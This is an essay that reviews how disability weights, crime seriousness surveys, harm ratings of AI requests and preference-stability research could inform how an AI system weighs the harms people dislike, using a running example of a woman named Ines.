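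In 2020, *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* described the Global Burden of Disease weights as the set researchers use most often. Some countries have since produced their own. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* gives weights for 210 states. Its weights for severe illness, such as 0.473 for cancer that has spread, are close to the international ones, but its weights for milder states differ more. Having had a breast removed, for example, has a weight of 0.064 in the Dutch set and 0.036 in the 2013 edition of the Global Burden of Disease weights. A developer in 2026 would have several tables to choose from, and the choice would matter most for milder harms, which are the kind an assistant is likely to cause.

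### Adding theft and snooping to the table

The surveys show that large numbers of people can compare described harms, including people who never went to school, who made up 43% of the respondents in Bangladesh. Researchers could use the same format for harms outside medicine, but they would have to change the question. Having a bicycle stolen doesn't make anyone less healthy, and neither does having a stranger read one's messages unless the worry makes one ill, so both harms would get a weight of about zero on the existing scale. Asking people which of two things they would rather avoid would cover these harms, but the answers would then measure wellbeing, which varies between people and places.

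Multiplying severity by time would also cause problems. Salomon and colleagues tested whether duration affects how people compare two people's health states by telling some respondents that both states would last for life and others that both would last a week. The two sets of results correlated at 0.981. This supports using one set of weights for short and long illnesses, but it doesn't show that four weeks of pain are four times as bad as one, because the two states in each comparison always lasted equally long. It's also unclear which duration to use for a theft, which may take a minute but affect the victim for months. Three Dutch studies in Haagsma and colleagues' review described a whole year instead, such as one with seven days of gastroenteritis and good health otherwise. A researcher could similarly describe a year in which somebody's bicycle is stolen.

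Death would be a poor anchor for harms like theft and snooping. Few people could say how many stolen bicycles are as bad as one death, and some would find the question offensive. A broken wrist could serve as an intermediate step. If people thought preventing ten cases of snooping did as much good as preventing four broken wrists, one case of snooping would be 0.4 times as bad as a broken wrist, or about half a day of healthy life lost on the 2013 figures. The comparison between snooping and broken wrists would still hold if the weight for a broken wrist later turned out to be wrong.

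A harder problem is that nobody inflicts the illnesses in these tables. The closest to a harm that people do to each other is annoyance from noise, which Charalampous and colleagues weight at 0.006 when moderate and 0.011 when severe, but traffic noise isn't meant to annoy anyone. Ines's wrist gets the same weight whether she slipped on ice, a careless passer-by knocked her over or somebody broke it on purpose. To find out whether she would mind these differently, a researcher would have to mention the other person in the description. As with the drug users, respondents might then judge that person's behaviour as well as her injury.

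## How are wrongs done by other people rated?

Unlike the tables of disability weights, surveys about crime include the person who caused the harm in nearly every description. Criminologists began these surveys because plain counts of crimes can mislead. The FBI's crime index rose as much for 100 extra pickpocketings as for 100 extra murders. In 1964, Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published an alternative in *The Measurement of Delinquency*, which weighted each offence by people's ratings.

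Sellin and Wolfgang used magnitude estimation, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had developed for measuring sensations. The researcher gives a reference offence a number, such as 10. People then give 20 to an offence they think is twice as serious and 5 to one they think is half as serious. Sellin and Wolfgang wrote 141 short descriptions of offences based on Philadelphia's police code and tried them out on police officers, juvenile court judges and students. They based their main scale on students' ratings of 21 offences.

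Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues (1985), in *National Survey of Crime Severity*, applied the method on a much larger scale. In 1977, 60,000 American adults each rated 25 offences from a list of 204. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which published the report, interviewers told everyone that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10. Ratings had no upper limit, so a few enormous answers could have dominated an ordinary average. Wolfgang and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. For answers of 20, 40 and 10,000, the ordinary average is about 3,350 and the geometric mean is 200. The researchers then rescaled the results so that stealing one dollar scored 1.

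The table gives some of the scores from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime*, a summary published in 1984.

| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| Bombing a public building, 20 people killed | 72.1 |
| Stabbing someone to death | 35.7 |
| Rape with no other physical injury | 25.8 |
| Shooting someone, who needs hospital treatment | 24.8 |
| Robbing someone of $1,000 at gunpoint, no physical harm | 9.7 |
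| Stealing $1,000 worth of property from outside a building | 6.9 |
| Stealing $10 worth of property from outside a building | 1.7 |
| Playing truant from school | 0.2 |

The bicycle theft has no published score because Wolfgang and colleagues used it only as an example and left it out of the analysis. In the full report, they warn against comparing the theft's 10 with the other scores, but the 1984 summary omits this warning. A system that learned from the summary could easily rate stealing Ines's bicycle as slightly worse than robbing her at gunpoint.

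### Do the scores behave like ratios?

The bureau interprets the scores as a ratio scale, on which a crime with a score of 20 is twice as serious as one with a score of 10. The usual test of a magnitude scale is whether the ratings follow a power function, in which multiplying the amount by a fixed factor always multiplies the rating by a fixed factor. Thefts from outside a building come close. The published scores for $10, $100 and $1,000 are 1.7, 3.6 and 6.9, and the formula

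seriousness = (dollars stolen)^0.27

gives 1.9, 3.5 and 6.5. Stealing ten times as much is a little less than twice as serious.

This result shows that people use numbers in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that an offence given twice the number seems twice as serious to them. Suppose people's answers were the square roots of how serious the offences seemed, so that an offence that seemed four times as serious got only twice the number. Their answers would still follow a power function, but with half the exponent.

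Different groups also use different ratios. Robert Figlio, one of the survey's designers, had earlier compared 216 students with 717 inmates of an adult prison and a juvenile detention centre. All three groups put the offences in much the same order, but they agreed less about how far apart they were. The students' ratings were the most spread out and the adult prisoners' the least. If a student rates two offences at 10 and 100 and a prisoner rates them at 10 and 30, we can't tell from the ratings whether they disagree about how much worse the second offence is or the student just uses large numbers more freely.

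### Adding the elements of a crime

Many crimes involve several harms, such as a robbery in which the victim loses money and is also hurt. Sellin and Wolfgang gave each element of a crime a weight and added the weights. Checked against the published scores, this addition mostly fails.

A bombing that injured nobody scored 24.5, and one that killed one person scored 43.9, so the first death added 19.4. A bombing that killed 20 people scored 72.1, so the other 19 deaths added only about 1.5 each. A system that added these scores would rate one bombing that killed 20 people as less bad than two bombings that killed one person each, which would total 87.8.

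The scores for other combinations have different faults. Shooting someone who then needs hospital treatment scored 24.8, and robbing someone of $1,000 at gunpoint without hurting them scored 9.7. A robbery of $1,000 at gunpoint that put the victim in hospital scored 21.0, less than the shooting alone. Breaking into a home had no consistent effect. Compared with stealing property from outside a building, it raised the score for stealing $1,000 by 2.7 points but lowered the score for stealing $100 by half a point.

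The small reversals may come from the survey's design. The bureau points out that nobody rated all 204 offences, so different people rated many of the descriptions being compared. That could also explain why beating someone with one's fists scored 7.3 if the victim needed no treatment, 6.2 if they needed a doctor and 6.9 if they needed hospital treatment. The design can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between 72 and 412.

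Respondents may have been judging the bomber, and someone who kills 20 people may not seem 20 times as wicked as someone who kills one. That would be a reasonable way to rate a crime, but a system meant to avoid hurting people would need to count every death, because each is as bad for the person who dies however many others die too. In a 1978 review of research on Sellin and Wolfgang's scale, the statistician Stanley Turner defended the scale as useful but conceded that its additive weights were not the best way to represent their data.

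### Harm and wrongfulness

The scores for killings show how much the ratings depend on who did what to whom. One person dies in each case below.

| How the person dies | Score |
|---|---|
| A parent beats a young child | 47.8 |
| A man stabs his wife | 39.2 |
| Someone injures the victim intentionally | 35.6 |
| A woman stabs her husband | 27.9 |
| A factory knowingly pollutes a city's water | 19.9 |
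| Someone drives recklessly | 19.5 |
| A shopkeeper knowingly sells bad cooking oil | 17.8 |

Blame seems to account for much of the variation in these numbers. If they measured how much people would dislike being killed, they would imply that husbands mind it less than wives do. More likely, some respondents imagined that the husband had been violent and blamed the wife less for killing him. Part of the variation could still reflect harm, since dying from a beating may involve more suffering than dying in a car crash.

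People also give high scores to crimes that hardly hurt anyone. Trying to shoot someone with a gun that misfires scored 16.4, only 1.4 points less than shooting someone and wounding them slightly. Using heroin scored 6.5, more than beating someone so badly that they need a doctor.

According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, Kelly and Winslow tried to separate two parts of seriousness in 1970 by asking 150 students and 40 police officers to rate 40 offences for offensiveness and disruptiveness. The two rankings didn't differ significantly, so the researchers concluded that these were not separate dimensions. This is weak evidence that harm and wrongfulness are the same thing. People could have used one general impression to answer both questions, and "disruptive" suggests damage to society more than to the victim. The misfiring gun and the reckless driver also show that harm and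 wrongfulness can differ, since someone can do great wrong but little harm, or cause a death without meaning to.

A system that learned people's dislikes from seriousness scores would get many comparisons right, because acts that cause severe injuries tend to be serious crimes. It would mostly make mistakes in cases like Ines's wrist, where a careless person does a lot of damage, and in victimless offences, where it might go to great lengths to prevent something nobody minds having done to them.

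### Prison sentences as weights

Some criminologists weight each crime by the punishment for it instead of asking the public. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud introduced in 2016, uses the sentencing guidelines of England and Wales. A crime's harm score is the default prison sentence for a single offender with no previous convictions. If the guidelines recommend a fine, the score is the number of days someone on the minimum wage would have to work to pay it.

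These indices are easy to calculate and cover every offence in the guidelines. Several British police forces use the Cambridge index, and researchers have made similar ones for Denmark, New Zealand and Western Australia. The Police Foundation (2017) illustrates severity weights with two towns whose crimes on one night have total scores of 1,006 and 1,297. It suggests that yearly totals could help police decide where to send resources. Such totals avoid the problem of the 20 deaths, because each crime contributes its full sentence. But adding sentences together to measure harm means assuming that a crime with a ten-year sentence does ten times as much harm as one with a one-year sentence, which the people who wrote the guidelines may not have intended.

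A criminal sentence expresses the judgement of lawmakers and officials, who consider how blameworthy the offender was as well as how badly the victim suffered. Using the default sentence for a first offence removes the effect of a criminal record but not of blame. If the passer-by who broke Ines's wrist committed no crime, the index would give her injury a score of zero, ranking it last of her three harms. Ines also ranked it last for wrongness, but she ranked it first for dislike.

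Sentences can also change when the harm to victims doesn't, as when the rape of an adult woman stopped being a capital offence in the United States in the 1970s. Police officers in Scotland have noted that the Cambridge index doesn't reflect Scottish sentencing guidelines, so the same theft could have different scores in Scotland and England.

Survey respondents judge crimes against unnamed strangers, so their ratings don't come from the victims' dislikes. But in the 1977 survey, people who had been victims of crime gave higher scores than people who hadn't. The victims may have known better how bad such experiences are, or they may have become angrier with offenders.

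### What intention adds to pain

Blame and dislike are different, but a victim may suffer more from an injury if somebody caused it deliberately. If so, a system that ignored the culprit's intention would underestimate how much the victim dislikes the injury. To test this, researchers have to keep the injury the same, change only the intention, and ask the person who is hurt.

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) used electric shocks, adjusting the voltage until each participant found the shocks very uncomfortable. Each participant had met a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Before some trials, the participant's screen showed two tasks, rating the discomfort of a shock and comparing the pitch of two tones. The partner, in the next room, seemed to choose which one the participant would do.

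In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock and the participant got it. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but the participant got the shock anyway. The experimenters had explained that the computer switched the choices without the partner's knowledge. Participants in both conditions saw in advance that a shock was coming, so surprise can't explain the difference.

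The analysis included 43 participants, who rated their discomfort on a seven-point scale. Those who received intentional shocks gave an average rating of 3.62, and those who received unintentional shocks gave an average of 3.00. The two groups had given similar ratings to practice shocks from a computer. The unintentional shocks became less uncomfortable during the experiment, but the intentional ones kept hurting as much as before.

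This is good evidence that intention can change how pain feels, but the effect could be tiny or quite large. The 95% confidence interval implied by Gray and Wegner's figures runs from about 0.05 to 1.2 points. It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from malice. The partner in the unintentional condition had apparently tried to spare the participant, and that kindness may have made the shocks easier to bear. The study compared a hostile partner with a well-meaning one, and neither resembles the passer-by who broke Ines's wrist, who wasn't thinking about her at all.

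The ratings measure discomfort, which is only part of dislike. If somebody broke Ines's wrist on purpose, she might also be angry and afraid that it would happen again, so the intention could affect her overall dislike more than it affects the pain. *The Power of Good Intentions*, a later paper by Gray, points out that intentions would seem to matter less for physical events than for social ones, since a slap is bad whatever the other person meant, while a smile can be friendly or not. If intentions affect even physical pain, they plausibly affect Ines's dislike of snooping more, because a stranger who reads her messages may do her no physical or financial damage, though none of these studies tested this.

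### Consent and betrayal

Lack of consent can turn something harmless into a severe harm. In the crime survey, rape with no other physical injury scored higher than a shooting that put the victim in hospital, yet two adults who both want to have sex do each other no wrong. Similarly, Ines might happily show a friend messages that she would hate a stranger to read. She might also lend the neighbour her bicycle but object if it were taken without permission.

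A table with one severity per event has a problem when severity depends on consent. No single number is right for "someone reads her messages", because the severity could be near zero with her permission and very high without it. A system would need to treat consent as part of the event. It would also need evidence from people who had no chance to refuse.

Betrayal is harder to measure. Ines might mind more if a close friend had read her messages than if a stranger had, because she would also lose a friend she trusted. The crime survey included many attacks by family members. The scores below are all for beatings with fists that put the victim in hospital.

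| Who beats whom | Score |
|---|---|
| A parent, a young child | 22.9 |
| A man, his wife | 18.3 |
| A teenage boy, his mother | 15.9 |
| A man, a stranger | 11.8 |
| A teenage boy, his father | 7.9 |

The bureau suggests that respondents took account of the victims' ability to defend themselves. This fits the whole table better than the idea that violence is worse within a family. For example, a boy beating his mother scored twice as high as a boy beating his father, though the betrayal is the same. Property crimes don't show a clear effect of betrayal either. Embezzling $1,000 from an employer scored 6.2, slightly less than stealing the same amount from outside a building.

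A study in Baltimore found the opposite pattern. In the early 1970s, Peter Rossi and co-authors asked 200 residents to sort crimes into nine levels of seriousness, and the residents rated crimes against someone the offender knew as less serious than crimes against strangers. They may have assumed that people who know each other had quarrelled and shared the blame. It would be dangerous to conclude that victims mind less when they know the attacker, because outsiders can easily imagine a quarrel that the victim knows didn't happen.

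### Rating harm online

Online harms often leave no injury a doctor could describe, so researchers have to find out what makes them severe. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and co-authors, draws on interviews with 52 people and card-sorting exercises in which participants arranged examples of harm. The framework has four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions along which severity can vary: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere.

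Reading Ines's messages could cause three of the four types at once. She would be upset, her friends might stop confiding in her, and the stranger might find her bank details. A description that mentioned only the bank details would miss most of the harm, just as the first description of deafness missed the isolation. The framework is useful as a checklist for writing survey questions. But the study was qualitative, and a list of dimensions doesn't show how much each one matters. A system would still need other evidence to decide whether deliberate harm to one person is worse than careless harm to five.

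*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) instead collected numerical ratings of requests that people might make to an AI assistant. The researchers wanted borderline cases on which people would disagree. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and a program selected 150 of these versions, many from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States each rated all 150.

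Raters imagined that someone sent the request to an AI assistant and got a helpful, accurate answer. They rated this from 0 (equivalent to asking about today's weather in Seattle) to 100 (equivalent to asking how to traffic children across borders). All raters therefore shared two reference points, whereas magnitude estimation with a single reference offence gives them only one. But the upper limit causes the same problem as capping disability weights at 1.

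Li and colleagues found that features of the requests, such as the kinds of harm they could lead to and the values at stake, explained about 27% of the variation in the 15,000 ratings. Traits of the raters, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained about 2%, or about 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

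Raters differed more than the 2% suggests. That figure covers only the traits that Li and colleagues measured, and only the tendency of some kinds of people to give higher ratings overall. A rater who was unusually strict about drugs and unusually relaxed about privacy could have an average score like everyone else's. Some of the unexplained variation is probably carelessness, but AI models predicted a person's ratings better when they had seen other ratings by that person, so some of it reflects lasting differences between people. The 27% looks low beside the 68% that a few characteristics of the crimes explained in the Baltimore study, but Rossi and co-authors were explaining average ratings, in which individual differences largely cancel out.

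The bigger problem for learning dislikes is that raters judged how harmful a request was, and nobody asked how much they would dislike suffering the result. Like the people who compare chatbot answers, they may have considered other things, such as how likely the person asking was to act on the answer, whether the answer was easy to find elsewhere, and how many other people might ask the same thing.

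After accounting for other features, Li and colleagues found that raters tended to give lower ratings to requests associated with psychological or social harm, and higher ratings to those associated with harm to children or self-harm. Raters may have thought that an answer was less likely to cause emotional damage, or that the assistant would be less to blame for it. A system that used these ratings to measure how strongly people dislike each harm would treat emotional harm as mild, and would be too ready to read Ines's messages.

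## Are the answers stable enough to count as preferences?

Researchers who run health and crime surveys usually assume that an answer reports something the person already thinks. Suppose one asks Ines to rate, from 0 to 100, how much she would mind a stranger reading her messages, and she says 70. If she would say 20 next week, or 40 if the question were worded slightly differently, a system shouldn't record 70 as the strength of her dislike.

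The same problem affects the judgements that developers use to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that a judgement could be.

| Kind of answer | What Ines's 70 would mean | How a researcher could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine preference | She minds snooping about that much | She gives similar answers on other days and to other wordings |
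| Constructed preference | She built an answer from whatever came to mind, such as a recent news story | Rewording the question changes her answer |
| Non-attitude | She had no view and named a number to be helpful | Her answers to the same question look random |
| Measurement artefact | She misread the scale or understood the question differently | Her answers are illogical, or an interview reveals the misunderstanding |

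### Opinions that people don't have

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. People didn't seem to be gradually changing their minds, because their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did.

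Converse concluded that some people had firm views and most of the others answered at random. For example, if 6 people in 20 have firm views and the other 14 toss coins, on average 7 of those 14 will repeat their first answer by luck, so 13 of the 20 will give the same answer both times. This explanation fitted best for the most abstract issue, the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity.

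People who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview answered questions about it much more consistently. The questions therefore worked for people who had an opinion, so bad wording alone doesn't explain the unstable answers. Answers were also steadier on issues that clearly affected a particular group of people than on remote ones such as foreign aid. Ines's answers about a broken wrist would therefore probably be steadier than her answers about a harm she had never considered, such as a company analysing her messages to predict her moods.

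### Preferences that depend on the question

Other answers are stable but depend on how the question is asked. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male students choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe one of the pairs. One bet offered a 97% chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1), and the other offered a 31% chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $1.50). Both bets are worth about $3.90 on average. People who chose the safer bet in such pairs often put a higher price on the riskier one.

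In a published interview, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices. Repeating either question alone would not have revealed the inconsistency, because he always chose the safer bet and always priced the riskier one higher.

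Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the reversal is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people choosing between bets have no natural starting point. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports an extended replication in Las Vegas, so the reversal isn't limited to students in a laboratory.

Severity surveys could easily have the same problem. If a researcher asks Ines what she would pay to avoid each harm, she can start from the shop price for the bicycle but has no similar starting point for the snooping. She might name a larger sum for the bicycle and still choose to lose it rather than have her messages read.

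Wording can reverse a preference too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They asked one group to choose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the one in which 400 people would certainly die, although it is the same as saving 200. The standard gamble for disability weights could have the same problem, because a researcher can describe the same treatment as having a 95% chance of success or a 5% chance of death.

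The amount people say they would pay to prevent harm can also hardly depend on how much harm it would prevent. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and co-authors asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told different groups that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents per bird in the smallest case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. The researchers also told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so some may have reasonably judged all three losses to be small. But a system that used such payments to compare one theft with a hundred could be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred.

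People may not recognise the preferences they have just given. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between unfamiliar texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. Ines might not notice a swap between two kinds of snooping, though she would surely notice if a researcher claimed that she would rather break her wrist than lose her bicycle.

### Inconsistent ratings of AI systems

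Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, the set of 150 requests that 100 people rated for harmfulness. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. In their main analysis of PRISM, 20% of similar pairs were inconsistent, but a robustness check with the same cut-offs gives 55%, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

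Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had given different ratings to the same reply, by the same model, to the same message. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

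This classification rests on the researchers' own judgement. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about such a reply, which helps explain why all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and thanks ended up in that category. PRISM's raters also judged replies as part of whole conversations, so "You're welcome" might deserve a lower rating after bad advice than after good.

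PluriHarms gives better evidence about harm. It contains three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to say the same thing in different words.

| Subject of both requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
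| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, over a fifth of raters changed their answers a lot, but the changes cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove that difference. One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0. The wording with the lower average asked how to "maximize reactor power output", which may sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't understand the rest of the request.

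Carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks, and the remaining raters judged clear cases sensibly. But there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out highly inconsistent raters raised the average harm ratings and flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. To find those raters, they used a measure that involves no repeated or reworded questions. Language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

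inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of their ratings were picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated requests on the same theme similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues split the 100 raters at the median, so excluding the inconsistent half would discard about 50 people. The consistent half's ratings averaged 13.19 points higher than the inconsistent half's, so this exclusion would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

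Discarding the inconsistent raters alone seems to have flipped about 11% of the verdicts, rather than 18.6%. The researchers simulated panels by drawing five raters at a time and calling a request harmful if most of the five put it above the middle of the scale. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%.

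Discarding these raters could bias the results. Li and colleagues chose requests of very different harmfulness, so a careful person should give very different ratings within a theme. A rater who gives every privacy request 80 and every request about money 20 has a ratio of 0. A careful rater who gives mild requests low ratings and serious ones high ratings, whatever the theme, has a ratio of about 1, the same as somebody who answers at random.

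The measure therefore can't separate careful raters from careless ones. The discarded half of the raters were more lenient, so removing them makes everything look more harmful, whether or not their answers were worse. The raters' demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted their ratios, so the filter wouldn't single out an obvious social group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. A fairer filter would use repeated questions, since a lenient person can still give the same answer twice.

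### The same feeling, a different number

Two people with stable preferences may use a rating scale differently. Suppose Ines and her neighbour would mind a broken wrist equally, but she rates it 60 and he rates it 90 because she saves high numbers for catastrophes. A system that took the ratings literally would protect his wrist at the expense of hers.

Anchoring vignettes, a method that the political scientist Gary King and co-authors described in 2004, can correct for this. The researcher asks both people to rate the same short descriptions of other people's situations, then checks where each person's answer about their own situation falls among their ratings of the descriptions. The numbers below are invented.

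| Situation | Ines's rating | Neighbour's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ana loses an umbrella | 10 | 40 |
| Ben breaks a finger | 50 | 80 |
| Carla breaks a leg | 80 | 95 |
| Own broken wrist | 60 | 90 |

Both people rank their own wrist between Ben's finger and Carla's leg, so the correction treats their answers as equal. But the correction gives only a position relative to the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions, because an answer can match a vignette or fall above, below or between them. Converting these positions into a number requires a statistical model with further assumptions.

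The correction assumes that each person uses the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes, and that everyone sees each vignette as equally bad. The second assumption is reasonable when the question is how far somebody can walk, but much less safe for dislikes. If the neighbour minds all injuries more than Ines does, he will rate Ben and Carla higher too, and the correction will erase a real difference. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing how much Carla minds, for example by saying what she would give up to undo the accident, instead of leaving people to imagine their own reaction.

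People may also differ in how they interpret the question. A survey question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups of people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Similarly, if Ines takes "how bad is it?" to mean "how much do you dislike it?" and her neighbour takes it to mean "how wrong is it?", their answers can differ even if they dislike it equally and think it equally wrong.

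Repeating a question wouldn't reveal that people understand it differently, because each person would keep giving the same answer. Researchers can instead interview people about how they understood it. They can also test for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer a question differently despite being similar on what the survey measures.

### Unstable answers as probabilities

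An answer that varies can still be informative, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The political scientists Pierce and Rose made a similar objection to Converse in their 1974 paper, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*. They analysed the same interviews with a probability model and rejected his conclusion, arguing that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude.

A simple version of this idea fits Converse's 13 in 20. Suppose everybody leans one way and gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time. The chance that someone takes the same side twice is then

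0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

or 13 in 20. If equal numbers of people lean each way, even a third interview can't separate this explanation from the one with 6 firm opinions and 14 coin-tossers, because both predict that just under half of people will take the same side all three times. But they have very different consequences for a system learning about harm. If everybody leans, asking each person often enough would reveal what they prefer. If most people toss coins, there is nothing to find in their answers.

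Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to treating variation as noise, and think researchers could extend the existing models. But they reply that many of the errors depend systematically on wording and task design, so averaging many answers doesn't cancel them out. This seems right for the reactor requests, where a million ratings of one wording would give a very precise estimate of a number that depends on the wording. A model could estimate the effect of wording if researchers had varied it, but somebody would still have to decide which wordings were fair. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student is a harder case, because neither his choices nor his prices were noisy, and no amount of data would show which a system should respect.

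### How to test a severity survey

Researchers can test for many of these problems, most easily by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so people don't simply remember their answers. They estimate that judging one person's consistency takes 15–20 repeated items. At a rate of 5%, that person would have to answer 300–400 questions, far more than the 25 offences each person rated in the American crime survey. A survey of ordinary length could still pool the repeats across people to find which harms get unstable ratings. Surveys should also let people say they don't know, since adding that option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

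Rewording a question is harder because the meaning has to stay the same. "How much would you mind this?" and "How much would this bother you?" are probably close enough. Researchers can give each version to different people without collecting extra answers, but to see whose answers change, they have to give both versions to the same person. If the rated severity of snooping moves from 70 to 40 with the wording, they should report that range or write a better question. They should also vary the number of harms, because if people rate ten thefts as no worse than one, their answers can't be used to add harms up.

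The order in which people read about the harms also affects their ratings. Ines may rate snooping lower straight after reading about a lost hand, just as the price people pay to avoid a pain depends on the other pains presented. Showing each person the harms in a different random order lets researchers measure this effect and stops it from always raising or lowering the same harm's rating.

The most demanding test is whether the answers predict real choices. Researchers could offer people money to let a stranger read a day of their messages, and check whether those who rated snooping as worse ask for more. They would have to allow for differences in income, and the offer would test only snooping that people agree to. Researchers couldn't ethically run the same test for severe harms, such as a broken wrist. They would have to rely on questions that had predicted choices about mild harms, and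 on people's ability to imagine an injury they have never had.

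## Is a thing as bad for people as they expect?

When Ines says how much she would mind a broken wrist, she is partly predicting what it would feel like. She could give the same answer every week and still be wrong. Someone who has broken a wrist could tell her what it was like, but they would be relying on memory, which can also be wrong.

How bad an injury is can therefore mean at least three things: how much Ines wants to avoid it, which is the strength of her dislike; how bad it feels while it lasts; and how bad she later remembers it being. A system that asks people beforehand measures the strength of their dislike, and one that asks them afterwards measures how bad they remember the injury being. To measure how bad it feels while it lasts, researchers have to ask people repeatedly during the experience.

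### Remembering pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students. They reported their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14.

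After 60 seconds, discomfort averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. During the long trial's extra 30 seconds, it fell by about 2.7 points. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, but 22 of the 32 students chose the long one when asked which they would repeat. Most also said it had caused less discomfort overall.

Kahneman and his co-authors explain this with the peak-end rule: people judge a past experience by something like the average of its worst moment and its last moment, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. If the worst moment of both trials was an 8, and the short trial ended at 8 and the long one at 6, the rule gives the short trial an 8 and the long one a 7. The students remembered the durations correctly on average, but didn't take them into account.

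One could object that the students preferred a gentle ending and thought it worth the extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues reply that nobody mentioned such an advantage, and they doubt anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. That seems right, though they didn't test it.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the same idea on 682 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which added mild discomfort at the end. Patients rated their pain every minute.

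| Measure | Usual procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes, out of 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort as remembered afterwards, out of 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as about 10% less unpleasant. The difference in how many came back could easily be due to chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history and similar factors.

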